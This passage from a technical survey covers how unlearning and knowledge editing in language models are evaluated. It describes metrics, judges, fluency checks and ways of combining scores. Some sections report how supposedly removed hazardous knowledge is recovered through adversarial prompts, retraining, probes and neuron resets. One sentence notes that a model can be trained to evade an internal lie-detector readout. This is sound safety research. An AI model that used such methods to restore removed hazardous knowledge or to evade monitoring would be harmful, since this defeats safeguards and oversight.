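| Training on invented facts | 46.3 | 38.5 | 55.2 | 25.8 | 725.9 |

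Every method that removed much knowledge of the target also damaged neighbouring knowledge. The instruction, which told the model to act as if it had forgotten the person, worked best on the forget set but lowered scores on neighbouring knowledge by 35 points. It had far less effect on the smaller model Phi-3. Jin and colleagues attribute this to differences in how well the models follow instructions.

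Nobody can retrain these models on data with every mention of Stephen King removed, so the right score for a model that has forgotten him is unknown. It is probably above zero, because a model can often guess the missing word from the words around the blank.

### Testing the metrics themselves

With so many scores in use, *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested the scores instead of the models. It used TOFU's 10% forget set and models with about 1 billion parameters, for which the right answer was known in advance. A good score has to pass two tests.

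The first is faithfulness. The researchers trained 30 models on the forget set's facts, in varied formats such as biographies and paraphrases, and 30 on similar text without those facts. Faithfulness is the probability that a score ranks a random model from the first group above one from the second, so random scores would get about 0.5.

The second is robustness, which they measured on unlearned models that had kept most of their utility and seemed to have forgotten. They compressed the weights to 4 bits, which adds no knowledge, and they retrained the models briefly on the forget set. With $m$ for the score's measure of remaining knowledge, the two results are

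$$Q=\min\Big(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},1\Big),\qquad R=\min\Big(\frac{\text{rise in } m \text{ for the reference}}{\text{rise in } m \text{ for the unlearned model}},1\Big).$$

If a score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 after compression, $Q$ is 0.8, which suggests that the original score understated what the model knew. If retraining raises the score by 0.2 for the reference model and 0.5 for the unlearned model, $R$ is 0.4, because the unlearned model recovers old knowledge faster than a new learner could acquire it. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

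| Score | Faithfulness | Compression ($Q$) | Retraining ($R$) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership attack (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength, the best of the 12 scores overall, measures how little of the correct answer the evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Exact memorization is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing. Teacher forcing exaggerates the success of edits, but it is useful for unlearning because it reveals knowledge the model wouldn't show on its own. The membership attack was among the most faithful scores, but compression alone often changed its result, which is a concern for MUSE's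 privacy score.

The test covers one dataset and one small model, and it didn't include language-model judges or forget quality. It also can't show which unlearning method is best. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by a harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO, a simplified NPO, came first with 0.53, but they note that other ways of ranking give very different orders. The retrained reference, which is the ideal model, got only 0.58 because its forgetting score was 0.31, so a method could beat it by forgetting more than it should. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, came last because its privacy score was 0.003, despite a forgetting score of 0.97.

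### Judges in place of word overlap

By 2026, high forget quality on TOFU was no longer very hard to achieve. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found that several fine-tuning methods scored above 0.91 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, although adversarial prompts could still recover most of the facts. The scores of prompt-based methods fell to near zero as the forget set grew, perhaps partly because the test gets stricter with more questions.

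Some researchers now ask a language model whether an answer contains the forgotten fact. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, put each question in several wordings and count the worst result. They report the relative fall in the judge's score on the forget set and the relative fall on the retain set. They call the first number "forget quality", but it involves no reference model and has nothing to do with TOFU's p-value. They add MMLU, a measure of how varied the model's text is, and a win rate, which shows how often its answers beat the original model's. The results below are for forgetting 20 TOFU authors with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ten real people with Phi-3:

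| Method | TOFU: forgotten (%) | TOFU: retain loss (%) | TOFU: text variety | TOFU: win rate (%) | RWKU: forgotten (%) | RWKU: retain loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 546 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 551 | 48.5 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 541 | 50.5 | 51.8 | 29.7 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 540 | 50.5 | – | – |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 236 | 11.0 | 85.4 | 36.1 |
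| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 558 | 58.0 | 81.4 | 22.7 |

ATWU, the researchers' own method, learns which tokens in a forget example carry the information, such as names and dates, and concentrates the unlearning on them. Models can now forget invented authors with little loss of the knowledge they should keep, but when the task was to forget real people, the retain score fell by more than a fifth even with the best method. The results come from single runs, so small differences are weak evidence. Tuning also matters a lot. RMU did much better here than in earlier comparisons because Yüce and colleagues searched properly for each method's settings.

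Their results also cast some doubt on extraction strength. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the difference in extraction strength between the retain and forget sets was almost the same for FUNDIAL (0.712) as for ATWU (0.717). But according to the judge, FUNDIAL had removed only 40.9% of the knowledge, while ATWU had removed 84.4%. Extraction strength uses the original wording of the answer, so a model can score well by suppressing that wording and still give the fact in other words.

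Judges also make mistakes. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues compared a judge's scores with ROUGE-L on 1,280 answers and found that the two usually agreed, with a correlation of 0.924. In 27 cases, the judge gave a high score for leaked information although few words matched. People checked ten answers and agreed with the judge on seven. Ten answers are too few to say much about the judge's accuracy, so an evaluator who relies on a judge should check a few hundred.

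### Nonsense and how to catch it

A model that writes nonsense when asked about the forget set does well on any measure of forgetting that only counts correct answers, because it gives none. When asked about an invented author's plans, one of Maini and colleagues' models began a sentence about a successful series and then repeated the word "running". *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) treats an overlap score far below the retrained model's as a sign of such output. That check needs the retrained model as a reference, while fluency tests can be run without one.

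The most common fluency test measures how varied the word sequences are. If $f(g)$ is the share of a text's word pairs that are the pair $g$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_g f(g)\log_2 f(g).$$

The entropy is 0 for a text that repeats one word, because it has only one distinct pair, and 3 for a text with eight different pairs, each used once. RWKU averages the entropy for pairs with the entropy for groups of three words, and its scores of around 700 seem to be in hundredths. In Yüce and colleagues' TOFU test, JensUn produced the most forgetting of any method, and the model's MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points. However, its text variety dropped from 546 to 236, and its answers beat the original model's only 11% of the time. Similarly, when LLMU was tested on WMDP, MMLU fell by 13 points, but the MT-Bench conversation score was only 1.00, the lowest possible.

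Entropy detects repetition but not random words, which score high because they are extremely varied. It doesn't detect fabrication either. In the RWKU results, the model trained on invented facts had the highest fluency score, although it had lost more than half of its factual recall. A judge that compares whole answers detects more of these failures.

The result of a fluency test also depends on its questions. RWKU tests fluency on general instructions, so a model that breaks down only when someone mentions Stephen King would pass. Dorna and colleagues measure fluency on the forget set. Nonsensical answers to these questions are a failure if the goal is to protect someone's privacy, because a model that had never seen the person would answer in normal sentences. A developer may not mind them if the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge. When Li, Pan and colleagues attacked a model that had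 undergone CUT, it produced gibberish, and they took this as a good sign.

### Refusals and substitute answers

A developer can also use an edit as a form of unlearning, replacing the original answer with a refusal, such as "I don't know", or a substitute, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower's location. Edit success is easy to score, but it doesn't measure forgetting. A model that had never read about the tower might guess Paris 10 times in 100 and spread its other guesses over dozens of cities, whereas a model successfully edited to say "Rome" would do so nearly every time. An evaluator of unlearning should therefore be suspicious of a model that gives the same answer to every rewording, even though this counts as success for an edit.

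When a model is trained to refuse, the evaluator should measure how often it refuses questions about the forget set and about neighbours, where every refusal is an error. In the RWKU test, training on refusals cut the score on questions about the target from 76.4 to 13.4, but also cut the score on questions about neighbours from 85.3 to 45.6. The evaluator also needs a test that a refusal can't block. The model still scored 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the target, so it had kept most of the knowledge and mainly learned to respond differently to questions. The truth ratio also helps, because it compares the probabilities of answers whether or not the model would write them.

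If unlearning replaces an answer with a substitute, the evaluation needs the locality tests from earlier sections, because a model taught that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can also start placing the Louvre there. The substitute is also a new falsehood, which matters more when it is about a real person than about a tower. Training on invented facts about the RWKU targets cut factual recall on unrelated trivia from 53.5 to 25.8. An evaluator should therefore score whether the old answer is gone separately from whether the new one appears, and have a judge check whether the new answer makes a false claim about someone.

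External memories can also be used for unlearning, and Lizzo and Heck count SERAC as one such method. The original weights still hold the knowledge, so the forgetting score applies only to the model and memory together. It no longer applies if the developer releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the base model without the memory.

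## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone or only suppressed

An external memory leaves the knowledge in the base model by design, but a method that changes the weights may leave it there too. If an unlearned model fails a direct question about Stephen King, its weights may no longer contain the answer, or they may still contain it while something stops the model from writing it. The score is the same in both cases, but suppressed knowledge may reappear when someone asks in another way or trains the model further.

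Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine that it had been 1949 and that the training text had said so. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should look the same in both worlds, apart from the randomness of training. With $Y$ for the true answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning process, the condition is

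$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0.$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information the weights contain about the answer. If both years were equally likely beforehand, knowing the answer provides one bit of information. If someone could work out the right year from the weights 90% of the time, the weights would contain at least 0.53 bits about it, even if the model always replied "I don't know". The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess.

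Computing this number for a real model would require retraining it in many imaginary worlds, so evaluators instead try to extract the unlearned fact from the model. Recovering a fact that can't be guessed shows that the knowledge was still there, but if they fail, the knowledge may be gone or they may have used the wrong test.

### Four kinds of measurement

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
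|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | Answers that the model withholds only from familiar wordings | Knowledge that none of the tested wordings brings out |
| Probabilities of full answers | Right answers that the model ranks first but doesn't write | Knowledge that becomes unusable whenever the topic comes up |
| Retraining on related facts | Facts that unlearning hid in a shared way | Facts hidden separately, each in its own way |
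| Internal inspection | Answers present in the model's internal states | Knowledge in the weights that doesn't reach those states |

Testing with **reworded questions** requires only ordinary access to the model. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning techniques on three model families. RMU and TAR held up well, but one change to the prompt restored 57.3% accuracy in a model unlearned with ELM.

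**Full-answer probabilities** help show whether knowledge remains, because a multiple-choice score also depends on the model's ability to pick a letter. Suppose a model is asked where the Eiffel Tower is and gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.25. If it gives the word "Paris" 0.04 and the other three cities 0.002 each, it still favours the right answer. A low letter score can also occur because the model has broken down. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), strong suppression cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to 26.8%, close to guessing, but the same model also gave empty responses to 91 of 100 open-ended cybersecurity prompts.

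**Internal inspection** often uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal states. Evaluators have to test the probe on facts it was not trained on, because it may have learned its training facts itself instead of reading them from the model. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, found that a substantial amount of sensitive information remained recoverable from internal states on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, even when the usual output scores indicated successful unlearning. A probe's failure to find an answer is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although prompts can still extract hidden answers from them. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can be trained to evade the paper's internal readout, and recommends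 using the readout alongside other checks.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In the simplest retraining test, researchers train an unlearned model on the removed facts and count the steps it takes to learn them again. The count is hard to interpret because any model can learn facts it is shown, and no particular number of steps separates recovering suppressed knowledge from learning it anew.

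In 2024, Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others. They chose facts that provide almost no information about one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and divided each set into five parts of 157. After unlearning all five parts, they retrained the model on four (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. Retraining can restore the model's tendency to answer such questions, but it can't teach the model the answers in the fifth part.

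To check that assumption, they used randomly generated birthdays. After retraining on four of the five parts, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Their main score is the recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

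One study tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference, and training on random wrong answers. It used settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

This rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 70.4%. With chance at 25%, the unlearned model has regained 45.4 of the 55 points above chance, or 83%. By either calculation, most of the knowledge was still there.

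Stronger unlearning didn't fully remove the facts. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set, which tests knowledge the model should keep, had dropped to 25%. Retraining still recovered much of the unlearned material.

They also tried the test on knowledge they knew was still present. They taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

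In ordinary unlearning of birthdays taught by fine-tuning, RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%, close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, though they tried only one dataset of facts taught this way. If they are right, benchmarks like TOFU, which teach invented facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

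The blog post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* offers an explanation for why a little retraining restores so much unlearned knowledge. Unlearning cuts the link between a question and its answer but leaves the underlying structure in place, and restoring the link is easier than rebuilding the structure.

Later methods resist retraining better. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) reports improvements on WMDP and on the historical dates, but also found a more effective retraining test, which uses ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions. A method that passes one version of the test may therefore fail another. Deeb and Roger note that in their own version, retraining on some facts might not expose the others if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. The test also doesn't work for skills such as coding, because practice on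 one problem helps with the rest.

### High forget quality and high leakage

Retraining requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues instead studied how much unlearned knowledge leaks through questions alone. They applied six unlearning methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU, and ran the adversarial test on the four that change the weights.

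That test uses 40 questions about two authors, each asked in eight adversarial styles, for 320 responses per method. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised the ones that failed. A judge model scored how much of the right answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak:

| Method | Forget quality | Average leak rate | Range over the eight styles |
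|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |

SimNPO had almost perfect forget quality but lowered the leak rate by only 12.8 points. Across questions, the correlation between any two methods' leakage scores was never above 0.29, so the facts that leak after one method are a poor guide to those that leak after another. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), the team's post on the Microsoft Research blog, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

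Some answers are easy to guess, but the paper doesn't report the leak rate for a model that was never trained on these authors. Its main example of a recovered fact is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name. The judge also accepted some wrong answers as leaks. The team checked ten responses, and two of the seven that the judge had marked as leaks were made up. One of these gave the jobs of the author's parents as architect and journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer.

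If $r$ is the leak rate of a model that never saw the authors, the share of the excess leakage that NPO removed is

$$\frac{87.5-72.8}{87.5-r}.$$

This is 22% if $r$ is 20%, and 53% if $r$ is 60%. A lot of the knowledge probably remained in either case, but the study's results don't show how much. The team could have measured $r$ with the reference model it used for forget quality.

Clever prompting may explain only part of the gap between the two scores. One of the eight styles is an almost direct question, and its leak rate was still between 77.5% and 82.5%. Forget quality doesn't measure what the model writes, so it could miss knowledge that fairly plain questions bring out.

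The team also translated the questions into seven other languages without any adversarial wording, and only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks. This low rate may understate how much knowledge the models retained, because a response counted as a leak only if enough of its words matched the reference answer. The rate was zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the models replied in those languages and the reference was in English, almost no words could have matched, whether or not the models retained the knowledge.

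### Looking inside 23 unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for the mechanism behind the low scores. They compared the neurons (individual units in the feed-forward blocks) of publicly released models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity material with the same neurons in each model's original version. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

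According to 新智元's Chinese news report on the study, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the researchers scored 23 unlearned models on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions in two ways. Some models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

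Jang and colleagues had found that the accuracy of a model's outputs correlated strongly with the accuracy of the underlying probabilities, and concluded that knowledge was unlikely to be hidden by the answer format. The two results may be compatible if the probabilities Jang and colleagues used covered only the answer letters, because a disturbance that spoils the choice of letter would affect both measures.

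According to 新智元, unlearning hid knowledge in the 23 models in two main ways. In some models, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the internal calculations. The methods that look most successful on the usual letter test work this way. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the model then suppresses it shortly before the output.

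Unlearning had shifted the models' internal signals in one common direction on cybersecurity questions. To test the first explanation, the researchers cancelled that shift in models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT. The share of questions for which these models ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, so even the full-answer test had missed much of the knowledge that remained in the models.

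The wording of the options can't explain the increase, because it was the same before and after the intervention. This answers the objection that the count of 14 could reflect wording rather than knowledge of cybersecurity, since test writers sometimes phrase the right option more naturally than the wrong ones. In several models, resetting a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons was enough to put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. The figures don't show that all 23 models kept their knowledge, and recognizing the right option is easier than using the knowledge in an attack.

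### When suppression is enough

A developer could argue that suppression is enough, because most people use a commercial model only by sending it questions, and knowledge that never appears in an answer does them little good. Deeb and Roger agree that safety may require only that information be hard enough to access, but they add that people tend to overestimate how well models resist adversarial prompts.

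*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, sorts unlearning into three levels by who could defeat it. The lowest level is behavioural suppression, where the model stops giving the answers under standard prompting. This defends against people who can only use such prompts. At the middle level, the knowledge is weaker inside the model but not entirely gone. The highest level, true forgetting, would hold even against someone with the weights, and the survey calls it an open challenge.

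The condition about standard prompting matters a great deal because Gupta and colleagues' adversarial test used only questions, and the models still leaked in about three quarters of cases. Suppression that weak does little more than prevent accidental disclosure. The developer's argument is much stronger if forgetting survives determined questioning and nobody outside the company can fine-tune or download the model. Even then, whether suppression is enough depends on the aim.

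The argument works best for copyright, when the owner's complaint is that the model reproduces a text. Suppression doesn't satisfy an owner who objects to the model containing the work at all. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) introduces a benchmark of requests to stop a model from reproducing particular songs and books. Suppression was often weak when the training data for unlearning was selected by simple text matching. Selection guided by the evaluation almost completely stopped models from reproducing the requested passages, but it damaged other content and, in some models, general abilities.

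Suppression may be enough to stop a chatbot from giving out someone's address, provided that it holds under adversarial questions, since a single leak can do the damage. It isn't enough for a person who wants the data deleted, because the information is still in the weights and other copies may exist outside the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, lists document stores, caches and the memories of AI agents as places where copies may remain. It also warns against treating a result from one version of a model as proof that the data has been removed from a whole deployed system.

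Suppression is least adequate for hazardous knowledge in a model with public weights, because anyone can retrain it. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about Deeb and Roger's study, argues that removing memorized facts about bioweapons would remove the worry that the model could pass them on. Suppressing those facts doesn't remove that worry. In a model that users can reach only through a company's service, suppression can still be a useful layer of protection alongside filters and monitoring. But the evaluator should expect persistent attackers, and anyone who steals the weights also gets the suppressed knowledge.

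### What a success score should state

RMU's results varied widely across three studies, so a report of "successful unlearning" means little without the name of the test. RMU was robust to Jang and colleagues' prompt attacks, leaked in 84.3% of Gupta and colleagues' tests, and had a recovery rate of at least 88% when Deeb and Roger retrained on pretraining facts. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different facts and partly different models, but quoting any one of them alone could mislead readers.

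Researchers who report an unlearning score should therefore say in which tests forgetting held and in which it failed. For SimNPO in the Microsoft study, the report could read: "Forget quality 0.999 on 40 questions; leak rate 74.7% over eight adversarial styles, against 87.5% without unlearning; not tested with retraining or internal inspection." Deeb and Roger also ask researchers to say whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to access. A method meant only to make access harder shouldn't be marked down for failing a retraining test, as long as nobody presents it as removal.

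Even a result of zero leaks needs to be reported with the number and type of attempts. If a model leaks nothing in 320 independent attempts, its true leak rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%. If those attempts are eight versions of the same 40 questions, they aren't fully independent, so the upper limit on the leak rate would be higher, and it wouldn't apply to untested styles of question.

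## Combining the scores and reporting them

Separate scores show where a method fails, but they often don't settle which of two methods is better. If one editor changes more of the target facts and another disturbs fewer neighbouring facts, the choice depends on how much disturbance an extra successful edit is worth. Any formula that merges the scores into one number fixes that trade-off, but papers rarely state it.

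### The harmonic mean

For CounterFact, Meng and colleagues combine the efficacy score (ES), the paraphrase score (PS) and the neighbourhood score (NS) in a harmonic mean:

$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{\mathrm{ES}}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PS}}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{NS}}}.$$

As with TOFU's model utility, one poor score pulls the result down sharply. These are their results for GPT-2 XL, with the ordinary average added for comparison:

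| Editor | Efficacy | Rewordings | Neighbours | S | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 76.1 |
| FT-L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 90.6 |

Plain fine-tuning and FT-L have nearly the same S but fail differently. After plain fine-tuning, the model also gives the new answer for most neighbours, while after FT-L it often fails to give the new answer when the edited question is reworded. Ranking the two methods by the ordinary average instead of S reverses their order.

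The relative weight of two scores in the harmonic mean $S$ depends on their values. If $x$ and $y$ are two of the scores, one extra point of $x$ raises $S by as much as $(y/x)^2$ extra points of $y$. For fine-tuning, one extra point on neighbours raises $S$ by as much as $(87.9/40.4)^2$, or 4.7, extra points on rewordings, compared with only 0.5 for FT-L.

$S$ also leaves out general performance. In Meng and colleagues' comparison of methods after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the fine-tuned model could no longer generate usable text but had the second-highest $S$, 67.6, behind MEMIT's 85.8. ROME also ruined the model, but its $S$ of 50.3 was more than double the unedited model's 22.4.

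*KLOD* does include general performance, but it takes the ordinary average of four scores. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results were as follows (the harmonic mean is calculated from the other columns):

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | General ability | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 1.18 | 100.00 | 62.11 | 41.04 | 1.98 |
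| UltraEdit | 35.85 | 18.80 | 6.38 | 60.80 | 30.46 | 15.73 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.33 | 59.40 | 15.80 | 25.46 | 45.25 | 30.34 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 | 49.85 | 6.82 |
| KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 | 63.15 | 57.19 |

The unedited model has a higher average score than the model edited with UltraEdit, and LocFT-BF has the second-highest average even though it preserved under 2% of the answers that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit's harmonic mean is well above LocFT-BF's. But the harmonic mean is very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. If LocFT-BF's locality rose from 1.87 to 5, its harmonic mean would more than double.

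### Success minus drawdown

In the SERAC paper, Mitchell and colleagues plot edit success minus drawdown to show how editors perform on larger batches of edits. A perfect editor scores 1, and an editor that does nothing scores about 0 if the base model never gives the new answers. At 75 simultaneous edits, drawdown exceeded success for MEND and for ENN, the method from *Editable Neural Networks*, so by this measure both were worse than no edit.

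The same paper gives results for ten simultaneous question-answering edits to T5-large. Retrieve-and-prompt finds the relevant edit with SERAC's classifier and adds it to the base model's prompt. The lookup editor stores the internal state that each edited question produces, and returns the stored answer when a new question produces a similar state. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores:

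| Editor | Success | Drawdown | Success minus drawdown | Harmonic mean of success and 1 − drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 0.986 | 0.009 | 0.977 | 0.988 |
| Lookup | 0.944 | 0.051 | 0.893 | 0.946 |
| MEND | 0.823 | 0.187 | 0.636 | 0.818 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.572 | 0.054 | 0.518 | 0.713 |
| Retrieve-and-prompt | 0.487 | 0.030 | 0.457 | 0.648 |
| ENN | 0.786 | 0.354 | 0.432 | 0.709 |

Retrieve-and-prompt beats ENN by subtraction, 0.457 to 0.432, and loses by the harmonic mean, 0.648 to 0.709. Subtraction treats one point of success as worth exactly one point of drawdown. ENN has 29.9 points more success and 32.4 points more drawdown, so it narrowly loses. With an explicit weight $w$, the score becomes

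$$\mathrm{ES}-w\cdot\mathrm{DD},$$

and the two editors tie at $w=0.299/0.324\approx0.92$. A developer who cares slightly less about drawdown than that should prefer ENN. The harmonic mean favours ENN because retrieve-and-prompt's success is so low. At its scores, a point of success is worth $(0.970/0.487)^2$, or about four points of drawdown.

The right weight depends partly on how often people ask about the edited facts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions are about those facts and the rest resemble the test's out-of-scope questions. ENN would then give the intended answer to about 30 more questions than retrieve-and-prompt, but would change about 3,200 more of the other answers. Counting every question equally means using a weight of 99, and retrieve-and-prompt does much better at that weight.

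However, drawdown here means disagreement with the base model, and some of the answers that changed were already wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 control questions, 135 answers changed but only 50 went from right to wrong. If the same share applied here, the editors would have lost 1.1% and 13.1% of the answers. Subtracting those losses puts ENN ahead, 0.655 to 0.476.

### Setting a limit on the damage

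A developer can instead set a maximum acceptable drawdown and choose the editor with the highest success within that limit. Differences in drawdown below the limit then don't affect the choice, and an editor that exceeds the limit is excluded however high its success.

A small change in the limit can change which method is chosen. SERAC wins at both 0.05 and 0.06, but if it is left out, only retrieve-and-prompt meets a limit of 0.05, with a success of 0.487. At 0.06, the lookup editor also qualifies, with a success of 0.944. It missed the stricter limit by 0.001, which is probably less than the sampling error. Developers should therefore set the limit before they see the results, and check whether a slightly different limit would change their choice.

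For unlearning, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) recommends bringing every method to a similar level of retention before comparing how much the models forgot. Evaluators can do this without repeating the unlearning, by mixing the weights from before and after it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, write the mixture as

$$\alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}.$$

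At $\alpha=1$ the mixed model is the unlearned model, and lowering $\alpha$ brings back more of the original. The evaluator lowers $\alpha$ until the model reaches the agreed score on material it should keep, then measures forgetting. Wang and colleagues point out that recovering retention this way weakens the unlearning. The comparison also reflects how mixing affects each method, so a developer who plans to release the unmixed model needs that model's scores too.

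### Plotting the trade-off

Most methods have a setting that controls how strongly they change the model. The evaluator can run each method at several strengths and plot each result as a point, with success on one axis and damage on the other. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The points that no other point dominates form the Pareto frontier.

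If one method is better than another on both success and drawdown, comparing them doesn't require deciding how much weight each measure gets. In the ten-edit results, MEND has higher success and lower drawdown than ENN, so no reasonable weighting makes ENN the best choice. This is a better reason to reject ENN than either formula gives. Only SERAC beats retrieve-and-prompt on both measures.

*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) calls simple averaging ineffective and reports the share of rival methods that each method dominates. For the ten-edit results, that share is 1 for SERAC, 0.6 for the lookup editor, 0.2 for MEND and 0 for the others. A method's share depends on which rivals are included, so adding a few poor ones can raise it.

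A plot can also show that a comparison at a single setting is misleading. In its main results, *KLOD* stops raising the new answer's probability at a threshold of 0.85, and has better locality but worse generalization than LocFT-BF. With the threshold raised to its maximum, KLOD scores higher on both, with 62.35 for generalization and 19.48 for locality, against 55.83 and 1.87 for LocFT-BF. It also keeps more general ability.

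*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) turns the plot for each unlearning method into a number. It rescales forgetting so that the original model is at 0 and the retrained reference, or another target, is at 1. At each level of forgetting, it takes the best utility that the method reaches at that level or beyond, and then calculates the area under the resulting curve. Suppose that a method has three settings, with forgetting of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 and utility of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. The area is

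$$0.5\times1.0+0.4\times0.8+0.1\times0.5=0.87.$$

The area gives equal weight to every stretch of forgetting, so going from 0 to 0.1 counts as much as going from 0.9 to 1. But only the last stretch may matter to someone whose private data is in the model. For one of its charts, the paper also rescales the areas on each benchmark so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This makes differences easier to see but hides their size. For example, areas of 0.90 and 0.92 could become 0 and 1.

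Plots compare methods fairly only if the researchers have searched for good settings for each one. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared the unlearning methods KL Min and RMU on LLaVA-1.5-7B and scored them by retain-set performance minus forget-set performance. When both methods used the same training settings, the results supported contradictory conclusions about which was better, and many runs made the model forget both sets about equally.

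### Rescaling general performance

If a summary leaves out general performance, readers can't see when it has collapsed. In Anand's runs, edit success was 1.00 with both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but MMLU accuracy was 0.6050 with MEMIT and only 0.2750 with AlphaEdit.

Adding raw accuracy solves only part of the problem, since guessing among four options gives 0.25. A better measure sets chance at 0 and the base model at 1. With $a$ for accuracy and $c$ for chance, the share of ability kept is

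$$K=\frac{a_{\text{edited}}-c}{a_{\text{base}}-c}.$$

The base model scored 0.6275, so MEMIT kept $0.355/0.3775$, or 94%, and AlphaEdit kept $0.025/0.3775$, or 7%. The harmonic mean of success and $K$ is 0.97 for MEMIT and 0.12 for AlphaEdit. Replacing $K$ with AlphaEdit's raw accuracy as a share of the base model's (44%) would raise its harmonic mean to 0.61, which would look like a moderate loss.

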